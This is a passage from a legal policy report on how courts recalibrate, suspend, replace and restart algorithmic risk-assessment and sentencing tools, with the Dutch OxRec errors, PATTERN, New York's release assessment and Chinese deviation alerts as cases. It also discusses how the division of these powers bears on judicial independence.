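| False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 32.5% | 62.5% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 71% | 60% |

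The false positive rates are now equal. The tool wrongly flags 120 fewer people in group A, but it also misses 120 more who go on to reoffend. The predictive value rises because the people still flagged have the highest scores. As always when base rates differ, equalizing one measure has made others unequal.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on what the tool predicts and what happens to the people it flags. If it predicts missed hearings and flagged people go to jail, keeping 120 people out of jail probably matters more than preventing 120 missed hearings. If it predicts serious assaults, many people would say the opposite. The court could also equalise the false positive rates by lowering group B's cut-off until its rate reached 30%. The tool would then wrongly flag 160 more people in group B, and nobody in group A would be better off.

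One objection to separate cut-offs is that they are themselves unreasonable differential treatment. Two defendants with the same score would get different recommendations purely because of their group, which is direct discrimination. The objection is especially strong here because flagged people in the two groups originally reoffended at the same rate, and the figures contain no evidence that the score exaggerated the risk in group A.

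The best reply is that equal scores do not always mean equal risk. For example, heavier policing may inflate group A's record. But the operator would have to prove this, and even then it would usually do better to predict an event that depends less on policing.

American law leaves the question partly open. The National Institute of Justice's 2021 review warns that a tool which uses race to correct its predictions raises constitutional concerns about equal protection, and it quotes legal scholars who call this difficult but not impossible. PATTERN, however, has separate models and cut-offs for men and women, which is easier to defend because a tool that ignores sex may overestimate the risk that women pose.

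The review also calculates that, to bring men's general scores into line with those of white prisoners, the Bureau would have to subtract 1.4 points for Black men, 3.4 for Hispanic men and 13.5 for Asian men, and add 15.2 for Native American men, which is nearly half the width of the current low-risk band. The review suggests that the tool may underestimate Native American prisoners' risk partly because, until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest records to the national system. The correction would then add 15 points to the score of a Native American man with a complete record because other people's records are incomplete.

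A court should treat separate cut-offs by race or ethnicity as unreasonable unless the operator proves that the same score means something different for each group and that no change applied to everyone would fix the difference, which few operators will be able to do.

### New York City's new release assessment

New York City went further and replaced its tool. The city's Criminal Justice Agency interviews people after arrest and advises the court on whether to release them before trial. From 2003 to 2019 it used an assessment of community ties and criminal history to recommend for or against release on recognizance, meaning release on a promise to return. Judges and lawyers received the result on a sheet of paper in their case packets, according to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural science firm that helped with the redesign.

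The new assessment was meant to reduce detention and racial disparities while keeping court attendance high. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, two research teams independently analysed over 1.6 million arrests from 2009 to 2015. They chose eight factors, six about criminal history and two about community ties. The recommendation depends on the resulting score and how serious the charges are.

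The results are also worded differently. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), the assessment now has three possible results: release on recognizance, "consider all options", and not recommended for release on recognizance. The middle result covers release, supervised release and bail. It avoids pushing the judge towards detention in uncertain cases, although a judge who wants guidance may find it useless.

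Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The new tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of them. Changes in actual release rates since 2019 should not be credited to the tool, because a new state bail law took effect at about the same time. A court that wants to know what a recalibration achieved should avoid starting it alongside a change in the law.

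The agency did prepare well to compare how the assessment was discussed in court before and after the change. In 2018 and 2019, it sent trained observers to arraignments to record whether anyone mentioned the old assessment, disputed its facts or raised questions about it. Its validation plan called for more observation after the change, as well as checks by charge, race, ethnicity and sex. Collecting such a baseline costs little, and a court cannot do it once the old tool has been replaced. In May 2025, the agency published a further study, *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025). It still gives the assessment to everyone arrested and held for arraignment in the city, according to its *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (New York City Criminal Justice Agency, 2026).

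### Updates to a language model

A tool that runs on a language model can change without any decision by the court, whereas a fixed formula stays the same until somebody edits it. Suppose a sentencing assistant proposes 14 months on average for a certain kind of theft. Over the weekend the supplier installs a newer model, and from Monday the average is 16 months. Nothing on the judges' screens shows the change. A defendant heard on Friday and another heard on Monday get different recommendations for the same conduct, with no legal reason for the difference.

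Suppliers often offer a model under both a general name, which always refers to the newest version, and a dated name, which refers to a fixed version. A court should buy the fixed version. Its contract should also cover the supplier's hidden instructions and filters, since changing these can alter the output without changing the version number. Before the supplier retires the old version, the court needs a few months with access to both the old and new versions so it can run them on the same closed case files and compare the results.

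A court that keeps using a fixed version of a model forgoes improvements, and an old model lacks information about recent changes in the law. A court can avoid losing a model when the vendor retires it by running an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own computers, but then it has to maintain the system itself. Either way, it should plan for regular, tested updates instead of trying to keep one version forever.

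Before replacing a model, the court can try two smaller changes. The first is to rewrite the instructions that go with each request, for example by telling the model to ignore household registration. This takes minutes and is easy to undo, but the effect is hard to predict. The model may still respond to related facts such as the address, and the new instruction may change its answers in cases that have nothing to do with registration. The court should therefore repeat the paired-case test and run a broad sample of ordinary files through the model.

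The court can also change the collection of cases the tool searches, for instance by removing sentences imposed before a change in the law. The collection can also drift if the software adds new judgments every night. Some of these will have followed the tool's own suggestions, so a harsh tendency in the tool will gradually look like agreement among judges. The operator should add cases in dated batches and mark those in which the tool was used.

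### Who sets the new values

Statisticians can calculate what each cut-off would do but not which one is right, a choice Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call normative rather than empirical. For PATTERN, consultants supplied the figures and the Attorney General chose the cut-off, which at least made clear who was responsible. But an attorney general would be a bad choice to set the cut-off for a court tool, because the office also prosecutes many of the defendants.

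The supplier should not make this choice either. Dou and Dou warn that discrimination is hard to correct in time if only the designers decide whether it exists and whether the system needs maintenance. A supplier may also prefer whatever change is cheapest to make. The decision should lie with a body inside the court system that answers for it publicly, here called the approving body.

If an individual judge could recalibrate the tool, her correction would change the output for every colleague, including those who disagree with her. Giving each judge a private setting would avoid this, but defendants with identical records would then get different recommendations depending on the courtroom. Letting her make the change herself has some merit, because she may have found the fault and every week of testing means more wrong recommendations. But she can already override those recommendations in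 her own cases.

A judge should be able to demand a recalibration, not just suggest one, because the operator could ignore a suggestion. A demand would require the operator to investigate, answer by a deadline and justify any refusal. Some operators will fear getting too many demands, but they can handle all demands about the same fault together.

### A procedure for changes

The time limits here are illustrations, like the numbers in the earlier specimen clauses.

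1. A judge makes a request that identifies the output, at least one case and the suspected fault. Parties may ask a judge to make one, and the operator may start the procedure itself. The operator first checks whether the inputs were correct. Within 60 days it proposes a change or refuses with reasons, and the judge may take a refusal to the approving body.
2. The operator runs the current and the proposed version on the same closed cases, leaving out any that it used to choose the new values. A second team repeats the calculation. They report how many people in each group would move across a cut-off in either direction and how the error rates would change, with a range where outcomes are missing.
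3. The approving body compares the proposal with at least one alternative and with leaving the tool alone. It publishes its choice, the figures and its reasons. Neither the supplier nor the judge who made the request may vote.
4. Before the new version starts, the operator informs all judges and the bar. In pending cases, both parties receive the old and the new output. The operator also looks for people still in custody who would now get a more lenient output, and notifies them and their lawyers.
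5. The approval sets a review date within six months, and a second one for when enough outcomes are available. On each date the approving body confirms, amends or reverses the change. Until the last review, the operator keeps the old version in working order.

The second team in step 2 has a precedent. When the consultants compared two versions of PATTERN, they and the Bureau's staff calculated the risk levels separately and checked that the results agreed.

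A correction can skip step 3 if it only restores values that the approving body has already adopted. The operator should make such a correction at once and record it. With PATTERN, for example, the Bureau corrected typing errors in the scoring sheets and reassessed 1,745 people, but left the new weights for the Attorney General to approve. The operator needs to know which values were approved, and nobody should guess when the sources conflict. Catalonia's auditors, for instance, found one cut-off in the documents and another in the code.

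Step 4 will meet the most resistance because it invites people to reopen decided cases. Limiting it to people in custody keeps the number of requests manageable, and the notice only lets them ask a judge to review the decision. The operator should not use a new version to reopen cases in which the output becomes harsher, since people who have kept to their release conditions should not lose their release because the software changed.

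In the bail example, the first judge's override form already contains most of the information needed for a recalibration request. The operator confirms the fault and proposes to stop counting hearings for which the summons went to an old address. It then runs a year of closed cases through the old and new versions. If clerks need to repair the postal data first, the court may have to suspend the score before this test. Once the approving body agrees to the change, the second tenant, who is still in jail with a score of 7, receives a letter with his new score of 5. His lawyer can take the letter to a judge the same day.

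## Suspending a tool, falling back and restarting

A recalibration can take weeks to test, and the court has to decide whether judges should keep using the faulty tool in the meantime. Suspension protects people from the fault but also removes the tool from cases it handles well. Brazil's article 8 and the EU's article 26(5) provide for suspension but do not specify how much of the tool to stop, what should replace it, or what evidence is needed to restart it.

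### From one case to the whole court system

A court can stop a tool in five steps, each broader than the last. The time limits in the table are examples. The approving body also decides on recalibrations.

| Step | Evidence needed | Whom to inform | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in one case | A reason to distrust the output for this person, such as a wrong input | Both parties and the operator | Until the case ends | Together with the decision in that case |
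| Suspension for one type of case or one group | The pattern trigger or a recurring error, found only in those cases | Judges who hear such cases, the bar and the supplier | 60 days | To the approving body |
| Suspension in one court | A fault in that court's data, installation or use of the tool | The same people, and other courts with the tool | 60 days | To the approving body |
| Suspension across the system | A fault in the shared formula or model, or the same fault in several courts | Every court, the bar, the supplier and the public | 90 days | To judges who took no part in the decision |
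| Discontinuation | A failed repair, or results no better than the fallback procedure | The same people, and anyone whose past case is under review | None | To judges who took no part in the decision |

Exclusion goes a little further than an override because it bars everyone in the case from relying on the score. An overridden score stays in the file, and the prosecutor can still cite it on appeal.

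The right step depends on where the fault comes from. If one court's clerks mistype addresses, only that court's bail scores are wrong. If the formula counts hearings for which the summons never arrived, every court has the problem, even if only one has noticed.

Suspending a tool for one group makes sense when nobody has tested it on that group, as with the Canadian tools in *Ewert*. But Kentucky's experience suggests that a recommendation to release protects judges from blame. If defendants from only one minority lose that recommendation, judges may detain more of them. A court that excludes a group should therefore keep release as the default for that group on charges where it is the default for other defendants.

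When a suspension's time limit runs out, the tool should stay off until somebody decides whether to extend the suspension, restart the tool or discontinue it. An automatic restart would bring back the same fault. Judges and parties also need to be able to appeal a refusal to suspend, because otherwise only people who want the tool back can challenge a decision.

### The Dutch pause of OxRec

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend within one or two years. Dutch probation staff had to complete it for everyone they assessed, over 43,500 times a year, and the result appeared in the reports that prosecutors and judges read.

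The country's justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, examined the software in 2025. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, its report, found that the software had calculated the score incorrectly since its introduction in 2018. The programmers had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, so the software underestimated the risk for detainees and overestimated it for everyone else. The weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571. The probation service had also dropped a question about severe mental illness in a way that treated everyone as healthy, which lowered the scores of people with psychosis.

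To measure the effect, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, through the intended and the actual calculation. For general reoffending, the risk category was wrong in about 21% of combinations (too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%). For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%. Because rare combinations count as much as common ones in these percentages, multiplying 21% by 43,500 does not give the number of people affected each year.

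The inspectorate warned the boards of the three probation organisations in July 2025. It thought the logical course was to repair the software as fast as possible and to halt OxRec if that took too long. It also admitted that it had not studied how a halt would affect the service, which expected a halt to cause serious operational harm.

The probation service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but paused OxRec only on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The service first consulted the prosecution service, the judiciary and the prison service, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Three other tools, for men accused or convicted of sexual offences, stayed in use. The inspectorate had found no programming errors in them, though two had never been validated on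 Dutch offenders.

About seven months passed between the warning and the pause, enough time for some 25,000 assessments at the usual rate. When asked in parliament why nobody had stopped the tool sooner, the responsible state secretary, Van Bruggen (2026), replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that staff first needed new working arrangements to maintain the quality of their advice. That justifies some delay, but seven months is harder to justify, because a service that requires a tool in every case should have a fallback procedure ready before anything goes wrong. Because of the delay, the pause also came after the most serious programming error had been repaired. An operator that needs months to prepare for a pause can at least print a warning on every report in the meantime.

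The legal basis for a forced stop was uncertain too. The inspectorate regards OxRec as a high-risk AI system, to which most of the EU AI Act's requirements will apply from August 2030. The probation service replied that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not require continued learning. It finds the inspectorate's view convincing at first sight, but sees room for doubt because people chose OxRec's variables in advance and the statistical method only set their weights. A suspension rule should cover any tool that gives a judge a score, including a simple points list, because a swapped formula does the same damage whether or not the software legally counts as AI.

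### Whether an alarm should stop the tool by itself

The probation service stopped OxRec by a reasoned decision. The alternative is a rule that switches a tool off as soon as a monitored measure crosses a set threshold. This is faster and leaves nobody to pressure, but it will switch off some tools that have nothing wrong with them.

Which method does less harm depends on the fallback procedure. Suppose a bail tool leads to 30 wrong detentions a month when it works and 70 when it is faulty. A wrong detention here means jailing someone who would have returned to court and committed no new offence. After an alarm, the court needs two months to find out whether the tool is faulty.

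| Fallback procedure | Wrong detentions a month | Extra wrong detentions if the tool is faulty and runs for two more months | Extra wrong detentions if the tool is sound and stops for two months | Share of alarms that must be right to justify stopping at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 35 | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Paper guideline | 40 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Unaided judges | 60 | 20 | 60 | 75% |

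If F is the number of wrong detentions under the fallback procedure and q the share of alarms that are right, stopping at once is better when

q × (70 − F) > (1 − q) × (F − 30)

which simplifies to q > (F − 30) / 40. The length of the investigation cancels out, because it multiplies both sides. If unaided judges wrongly detained 80 people a month, stopping would do harm even when the alarm was right.

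The share of alarms that are right depends mostly on how common faults are. Suppose a monitor checks 100 tools, catching 80% of faulty ones and wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. If ten tools are faulty, it raises 8 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones on average, so 64% are right. Automatic suspension is then worthwhile if the court can fall back on the tool's previous version or the guideline, but not if judges would have to decide unaided. If only one tool is faulty, 14% of alarms are right, and automatic suspension is worthwhile only if the court can fall back on the previous version.

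The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out offences by people the court releases. It also doesn't show who is wrongly detained. If the faulty tool's 40 additional wrong detentions are all of tenants, a court may prefer a fallback procedure with nearly as many errors spread evenly. The court should also compare the gap between groups under the tool with the gap under the fallback.

Automatic suspension is the better choice for faults that software can confirm by itself. The operator can keep a few dozen test files with hand-calculated scores and run them through the tool every night. If a tool with a fixed formula returns a different score, it should stop until a person has checked it. Such a test would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas on the first day.

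A statistical alarm doesn't show what caused it, so someone has to decide how much of the tool's use to suspend. Ten working days should be enough. The specimen pattern clause gives the operator up to 60 days to justify a gap, and this decision settles only whether the tool runs in the meantime. If nobody decides in time, the tool should stop wherever the alarm applies, so that people who want to keep it have a reason to respond. Reviews prompted by disorder should not stop the tool by default, because a crowd could then stop it by keeping the court too busy to decide.

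### What takes the tool's place

The previous version of a tool is usually the easiest fallback because judges already know it, but it helps only if it lacks the fault. A court can return to last month's language model if the fault began with an update. OxRec had no sound earlier version because its errors dated from 2018.

A paper guideline, such as a one-page list of factors and points, keeps decisions fairly consistent and works during a power cut. Somebody has to write it and test it on closed files before a suspension. It can also repeat the software's fault. A bail checklist that adds points for missed hearings will treat the tenant just as badly as the software did, unless it also requires the judge to check where the summonses were sent.

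Judges can always fall back on unaided judgment, but it has biases of its own. Mazaraki and Honcharuk describe how fatigue and a full docket shift judges' decisions. Judges can also still anchor on the first number they see, which may be the prosecutor's request once a sentencing tool is switched off. A court can reduce this risk by having both sides submit their figures at the same time.

The Wisconsin trial and the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang differ on whether judges do worse without a tool, and both examined tools that worked as intended. During a suspension, the court needs to compare unaided judges with the faulty tool, and only its own records make that possible. If judges write down a provisional view before they see any output, the court already has an estimate of how they would decide without the tool and how equally they would treat people.

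Dutch probation staff fell back on a method between a guideline and unaided judgment. They still complete a questionnaire on nine areas of a person's life, including housing, money and addiction, and form a structured opinion. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid writes that a second reader or a review by colleagues can replace OxRec as the final check. This sensibly preserves most of the old procedure, but the ministry gave no figures on how well these opinions predict reoffending. The service had also told staff, in a training podcast quoted by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. Either that was true and a second reader adds little, or the service had wrongly taught staff to distrust a skill it now depends on.

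A second reader is most useful if she writes down her own estimate before she sees her colleague's, because otherwise the colleague's estimate becomes the new anchor.

A tool can also stop working without anyone deciding to suspend it. In July 2025, the Dutch prosecution service suffered an IT breach, and an external commission had to examine its effects on the rest of the justice system, according to *Reactie op het rapport ICT-inbreuk Openbaar Ministerie* (2026), a government letter to parliament. A court that stores its paper guideline only on the network that runs the tool could lose both at once.

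### Skills and backlog

The fallback procedure that is best in theory may need more staff time than the court has. Having a second reader spend half an hour on each of 43,500 assessments a year would take 21,750 hours, the work of about 14 full-time staff.

Backlogs also outlast the suspension. Suppose a court receives 100 cases a week and can decide 105 with its tool. Without it, each case takes 20% longer, so the court decides only 87.5 and falls behind by 12.5 a week. After eight weeks, 100 cases are waiting. Once the tool returns, the court can clear only five of them a week, so it needs 20 weeks to catch up. People in jail awaiting a hearing bear much of that delay, and the figures in the previous table do not include them.

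Courts that have used a drafting tool to raise their output have the least room to suspend it. If a suspension slowed Shenzhen's judges from their 2025 pace to their 2024 pace, a third of their cases would go undecided. These courts could still suspend the tool for one type of case at a time, starting with the types where errors do the most harm. They could also switch off only the faulty function, such as drafting the reasoning, and keep the running record of the hearing.

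Loss of skill is harder to notice. Because OxRec was compulsory, a probation officer hired after 2018 may never have written a report without it. The yearly practice day helps, but only if newer staff take part. A court can also borrow experienced judges from elsewhere for the first weeks of a suspension, and hear detention cases before disputes that can wait. If it can't staff any fallback procedure for a whole system, it should say so publicly in advance, because it then has little practical power to suspend that system.

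### People already judged with the faulty tool

Switching off a tool does not help the people it has already harmed, who must first be identified. Van Bruggen told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether OxRec's errors changed probation officers' advice, let alone a court's decision, because human judgment cannot be reconstructed.

She is right about the effect on each decision, but the service could still identify people whose risk category was too high. The formula is public, and the inspectorate notes that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, so much of that data presumably still exists. Running the data through the corrected formula would produce a list of names. The form never asked about severe mental illness, so the list would be incomplete for people who have it, but that omission made their scores too low. The inspectorate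 also found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate. The search could start with these, but there may be others, because only a selection of Dutch judgments appears online.

Better records would have reduced the problem that Van Bruggen describes. Suppose a corrected bail score changes "detain" to "release" for 1,500 past defendants, and judges jailed 400 of them. In 280 of these cases, the judge had written "detain" on the override form before seeing the score. In the other 120, the score may well have changed the judge's mind. If 30 of those 120 people are still in jail, a judge can review their cases within days. Judges should review the 280 cases next, because the first judge's initial view may have rested on the same wrong fact in the file.

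In this case, people under supervision or bound by conditions should also get the notice that people in custody receive after a recalibration. The notice should explain how to get a lawyer and a new decision. People whose restrictions have ended may be hard to trace, so the court can publish a general notice and let them ask for their own result.

Many corrections will raise a person's risk category. In the OxRec simulation, the category was too low about twice as often as it was too high. As with a recalibration, the court should not reopen cases where the category was too low, but probation staff can still use the correct risk at the person's next regular supervision review.

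How far a court can reopen a case depends on the kind of decision. Bail is provisional, and a parole board can bring forward the next hearing, but final sentences are much harder to reopen. Under article 457 of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure, new facts justify reopening a conviction only if they would probably have led to an acquittal, another end to the prosecution or a conviction under a less serious provision. The likelihood of a shorter sentence for the same offence is not enough, so a wrong risk score will rarely qualify.

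There are good reasons for such limits. A new hearing can be painful for victims, and most sentences would stay the same because the offence matters more than the score. But the person in prison had no means of finding the error, and the state wrote the software. A legislature can respect both interests by letting people still serving their sentence apply for resentencing for a limited period, perhaps a year. The applicant would have to show only that the corrected output is more lenient, not that it would have changed the sentence. A judge who does not see the old score would then decide again.

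Civil cases raise a different problem. If compensation software produced figures that were too low for women, the employers who paid relied on final judgments and did nothing wrong. The court system is better placed than those employers to pay the difference.

### What a tool must pass before it returns

The probation service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, and the ministry expected to update parliament in the autumn of 2026. Before restarting OxRec, the service has to verify the whole software implementation and investigate whether the neighbourhood score and income lead to discrimination. It has also commissioned a data protection assessment. These are sound conditions, but meeting them would not show that advice is better with OxRec than without it. A fuller set of tests has five parts.

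| Question | Test | The tool stays off if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software do what its documents describe? | A second team programs the formula separately and compares the results | Any score differs without an explanation |
| Does it predict well for these people now? | Recent local cases with known outcomes | Ranking or calibration is poor, overall or for a group |
| Does it still treat groups unequally? | The measures in the pattern clause | The gap reaches the threshold and no accepted reason explains it |
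| Is it better than the fallback procedure? | A staggered restart | Decisions are no more accurate or equal with the tool |
| Can judges use it properly? | Practice files with planted errors | Judges miss most of the errors |

The first test of a fixed formula with a limited number of answers can cover every combination. The inspectorate has already compared more than 2.9 million combinations, and the service can repeat that comparison until no difference remains. A language model accepts unlimited inputs, so a court can only test it on a large sample.

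OxRec shows why the second test matters even when the software is correct. Its weights come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. When the developer tried it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, the chance that a reoffender scored higher than a non-reoffender was 68%, compared with 75% in Sweden. The developer then lowered everyone's risk in the same way, which did not improve the ranking. The inspectorate recommends regular retraining.

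Outside evaluators need real case files for this work, but the law may keep those files closed. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Special Order for Access to Juvenile Records by Evident Charge* shows one solution. The court had hired a firm to validate the risk tool it uses when young people enter the system, and local law lets it open juvenile records by special order to people with a professional interest. A court should prepare such an order in advance so that evaluators don't have to wait for data while the tool is suspended.

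The Dutch human rights institute treats neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service has written that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted probability by only 0–2% on average. If that is right, the service will struggle to justify keeping the score. Law professor Gijs van Dijck warned about this input in 2020, and the service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination over the next five years.

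The suspension makes the fourth test possible. The operator can restart the tool in a randomly chosen half of the courts and leave the others on the fallback procedure for six months. Since both halves work in the same period, a new law or a crime wave affects them equally. After six months, the court will know about missed hearings, detention rates and gaps between groups, though outcomes such as new convictions take longer.

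If the tool has not passed within a year, the court should discontinue it and require a new approval for any successor. The operator must still keep the old version and its records until the reviews of past cases end. Brazil's rules on prohibited tools also usefully require the court to record why it withdrew the tool, so that the National Council of Justice's AI committee can prevent similar cases elsewhere.

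## Dividing the powers so that judges stay independent

The operator can use the override form from the bail example to find other tenants whose summonses went to an old address. But a court president could also use these forms to show that the judge departed from the tool 40 times last year, more than any colleague, and pass her over for promotion. A judge who expects this will follow the tool whenever she is in doubt. The defendant then doesn't get an independent decision, and the court loses the evidence of the tool's faults that her overrides would have provided.

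A court that kept no records would avoid this problem but could never detect a pattern of unequal treatment. A court therefore has to keep records, control who sees them, and separate decisions about the tool from decisions about judges' careers.

### Deviation alerts in Chinese courts

China has gone furthest in linking a tool's output to the supervision of judges, at least on paper. Lim and Akdemir write that if a judge's draft departs materially from what Faxin 2.0 recommends, the software records a deviation alert linked to her account. It also time-stamps every search she makes and every recommendation she accepts or overrides. These data feed performance dashboards that her supervisors can see. In their example, a judge proposes damages outside the range of similar judgments, and her case is queued for a superior to review.

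The Shanghai 206 System starts earlier by directing police and prosecutors to the evidence they need for a conviction. It transcribes recordings, turns the case file into a checklist, calculates a measure of social harm and suggests similar cases with their sentences. According to Lim and Akdemir, it also produces an alert linked to the judge's account when a decision departs from its output.

The evidence for these details is thin. For Faxin 2.0's alerts and logs, Lim and Akdemir cite a white paper from 2019, a year before the system went live. They cite no source for the 206 System's alerts. In one passage they describe review by superiors as mandatory, and in another as a possible result of an alert. They also warn that these systems may work differently in practice from how officials describe them.

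Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* supports the general picture with fieldwork as well as documents. He reports that judges must justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed, and that some platforms propose "corrections" automatically. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo does not link these findings to Faxin 2.0 or the 206 System, or estimate how many courts work this way.

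Papagianneas studied two other platforms, one run by the Jiangxi High Court and one by a court in the city of Yibin. He concluded that they give court leaders a more systematic way to find cases to intervene in. But he relied mainly on reports that court officials write for other officials, and he did not examine how judges use the platforms.

Several accounts also share a source, *Automating Fairness?*, a 2021 article by Rachel Stern and colleagues. Lim and Akdemir cite it when discussing Faxin. Satterthwaite, the UN's expert on judicial independence, cites only this article for a similar description of Chinese courts in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025). Papagianneas and Junius summarise the article's concerns. Stern and colleagues raise the open question of how constant surveillance will change judges' behaviour. They also suspect that the reforms are more about winning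 political credit for technology than about running courts better. If so, some systems may do less than their official descriptions promise.

Deviation alerts probably exist, and some probably reach court managers. None of these sources reports how often an alert leads to a review, or whether a judge has suffered for ignoring one. But judges may conform even if nobody has been punished, because their appraisals already depend on how many cases they close, how often higher courts reverse them and how closely they follow higher courts' guidance. Lim and Akdemir point out that following the tool may therefore be a rational career strategy.

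### The case for consistency

Chinese officials have serious reasons for wanting judges to rule more consistently. Courts in the largest cities have well-trained judges, but Lim and Akdemir note that basic courts in poorer regions often lack judges with a formal legal education. Two workers with the same injury may therefore receive very different sums depending on where they live. A tool that shows the judges in both cases the same range of awards could help the worker who would have received less.

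Corruption is another reason for the alerts. Chinese courts were long vulnerable to local political and business interests, which Papagianneas says led to many scandals. An alert might expose a judgment that somebody paid for. It could also help an honest judge refuse a request from a local official, because she could say that the system would flag the result.

Papagianneas and Junius add that tighter control over judges may be the purpose of the reforms, though critics such as Stern and colleagues treat it as an unwanted side effect. In the official view, a procedure is fair when courts apply it in the same way to everyone. Critics who judge the reforms by how much independence they leave to judges are therefore applying a standard that the reforms' designers do not share.

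This explains the policy but doesn't show that it produces fair results. If a compensation tool learned from judgments that paid women too little, a judge who awards a woman the right sum will set off the alert. A bribed judge can also avoid the alert by staying within the range.

The worker in the poorer region benefits because his judge sees the range, and her superiors don't need to see whether she followed it. Detecting bribes does require someone else to check where judges departed from the range, but an independent investigator can do that without giving court managers a list of every judge's departures.

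### Legal limits on internal review

The UN's Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary, adopted in 1985, require judges to decide cases without improper influence, "direct or indirect, from any quarter or for any reason". This wording covers pressure from colleagues and court managers as well as from governments, but it is too general to determine which kinds of deviation alert are acceptable.

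In July 2024 the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *Hann-Invest* on how a Croatian appeal court checked its decisions for consistency. The case did not involve software. After a panel of judges had decided an appeal, a "registrations judge" who had not heard it could refuse to register the decision, which stopped it from reaching the parties. He could send it back to the panel with comments. If the panel stood firm, he could ask for a meeting of the judges in that section of the court, who could adopt a legal position that the panel had to follow.

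The CJEU held that both practices violated the right to effective judicial protection. Croatian legislation did not appear to give the registrations judge this power, and no clear criteria limited it. In one case he objected that the panel's decision conflicted with two earlier rulings, although it agreed with a third. In another he relied on rulings that came after the decision. In the last he simply disagreed with the panel. Most of the judges at a section meeting had not heard the case. Nobody told the parties about the meeting, so they could not present arguments to it.

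The ruling still allows courts to pursue consistency. A judge outside the panel may refer a case to a larger panel of the same court if the original panel has not yet deliberated, legislation clearly states when this can happen, and the parties can take part. The original panel may also make the referral.

Applied to deviation alerts, the ruling suggests the following results. These are inferences, since the CJEU has not ruled on such software.

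| What happens after an alert | Likely result under *Hann-Invest* |
|---|---|
| Only the judge sees it, and she remains free to ignore it | Lawful, because nobody outside the case intervenes |
| Her superiors can later look up her alerts by name | Doubtful, because judges also need protection from indirect influence |
| She has to convince court leaders before she can issue the judgment | Unlawful, because people who did not hear the case can hold it up |
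| A manager sends the case to a larger panel | Lawful only before deliberation, under clear legislation and with the parties present |

In the last design, the software compares a finished draft with earlier judgments, so it raises the alert after the judges have deliberated, when a manager may no longer refer the case. A court that wants such referrals would have to run the comparison on the facts and claims before the panel meets.

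In the judgment, the CJEU uses "internal" differently from most writers on internal independence. For the court, the internal aspect of independence means impartiality between the parties, and pressure from colleagues is part of the external aspect.

*Hann-Invest* matters throughout the EU, though it does not bind Chinese courts. Bačić Selanec and Petrić, in *New Frontiers for Article 19(1) TEU*, note that the CJEU went against the opinion of its Advocate General, who advises it on how to rule. They think the judgment may begin close scrutiny of how ordinary national courts work, including in countries whose governments are not attacking the judiciary. Sanz-Caballero (2025) also discusses the Croatian practice as interference from inside the judiciary. An EU court that bought software to do the registrations judge's job could expect a challenge.

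The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, is more relaxed about technology. Its Opinion No. 26, *Moving forward* (2023), welcomes software that finds earlier judgments on the same issue, because consistent decisions increase confidence in the courts. It suggests that predicted outcomes could help judges evaluate their own conclusions. It also accepts performance indicators, such as how long judges take to deliver a judgment. But unlike speed, a judge's rate of agreement with a tool can be raised only by changing her decisions.

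Satterthwaite recommends that judges decide whether to adopt any technology that might affect their decisions, after consulting technologists, lawyers and the public. This protects courts from governments and suppliers, but it doesn't settle which judges should decide, so a court president could still impose a tool on reluctant colleagues.

### Who should hold each power

The matrix gives each power to the people who can use it with the least risk to other judges' independence. A shared tool is one that several courts use.

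| Holder | Override | Recalibration | Suspension | Discontinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Decides in her own cases | Can demand an investigation | Excludes the tool from her own case; can demand a wider suspension | Can propose it |
| The court's judges together | No role | Decide if only their court uses the tool | Decide for their own court | Decide if only their court uses the tool |
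| The court president | No role and no access to the records | Carries out the decision | Can stop the tool in an emergency until the judges vote, within ten working days | Carries out the decision |
| A judicial council | No role | Decides for shared tools | Decides for the whole court system | Decides for shared tools |
| A ministry or regulator | No role | Can report a fault and require an answer | Can request it; can order it only under legislation and subject to review by a court | Can request it |
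| The supplier | No role | Proposes and builds changes, but installs none without approval | Warns of faults and stops the tool when told to | Hands over data and records |

As with recalibration, an individual judge should be able to demand an investigation but not to switch off her colleagues' tool.

The court's judges acting together are a better choice, since nobody imposes the decision from above. In a large court they can elect a committee, and very small courts can form one with neighbouring courts. The judges might keep a biased tool because it saves them time, so once the pattern trigger applies, they should decide only how much of the tool to stop and for how long. If the same judges also approve changes to the tool, appeals should go to judges from another court.

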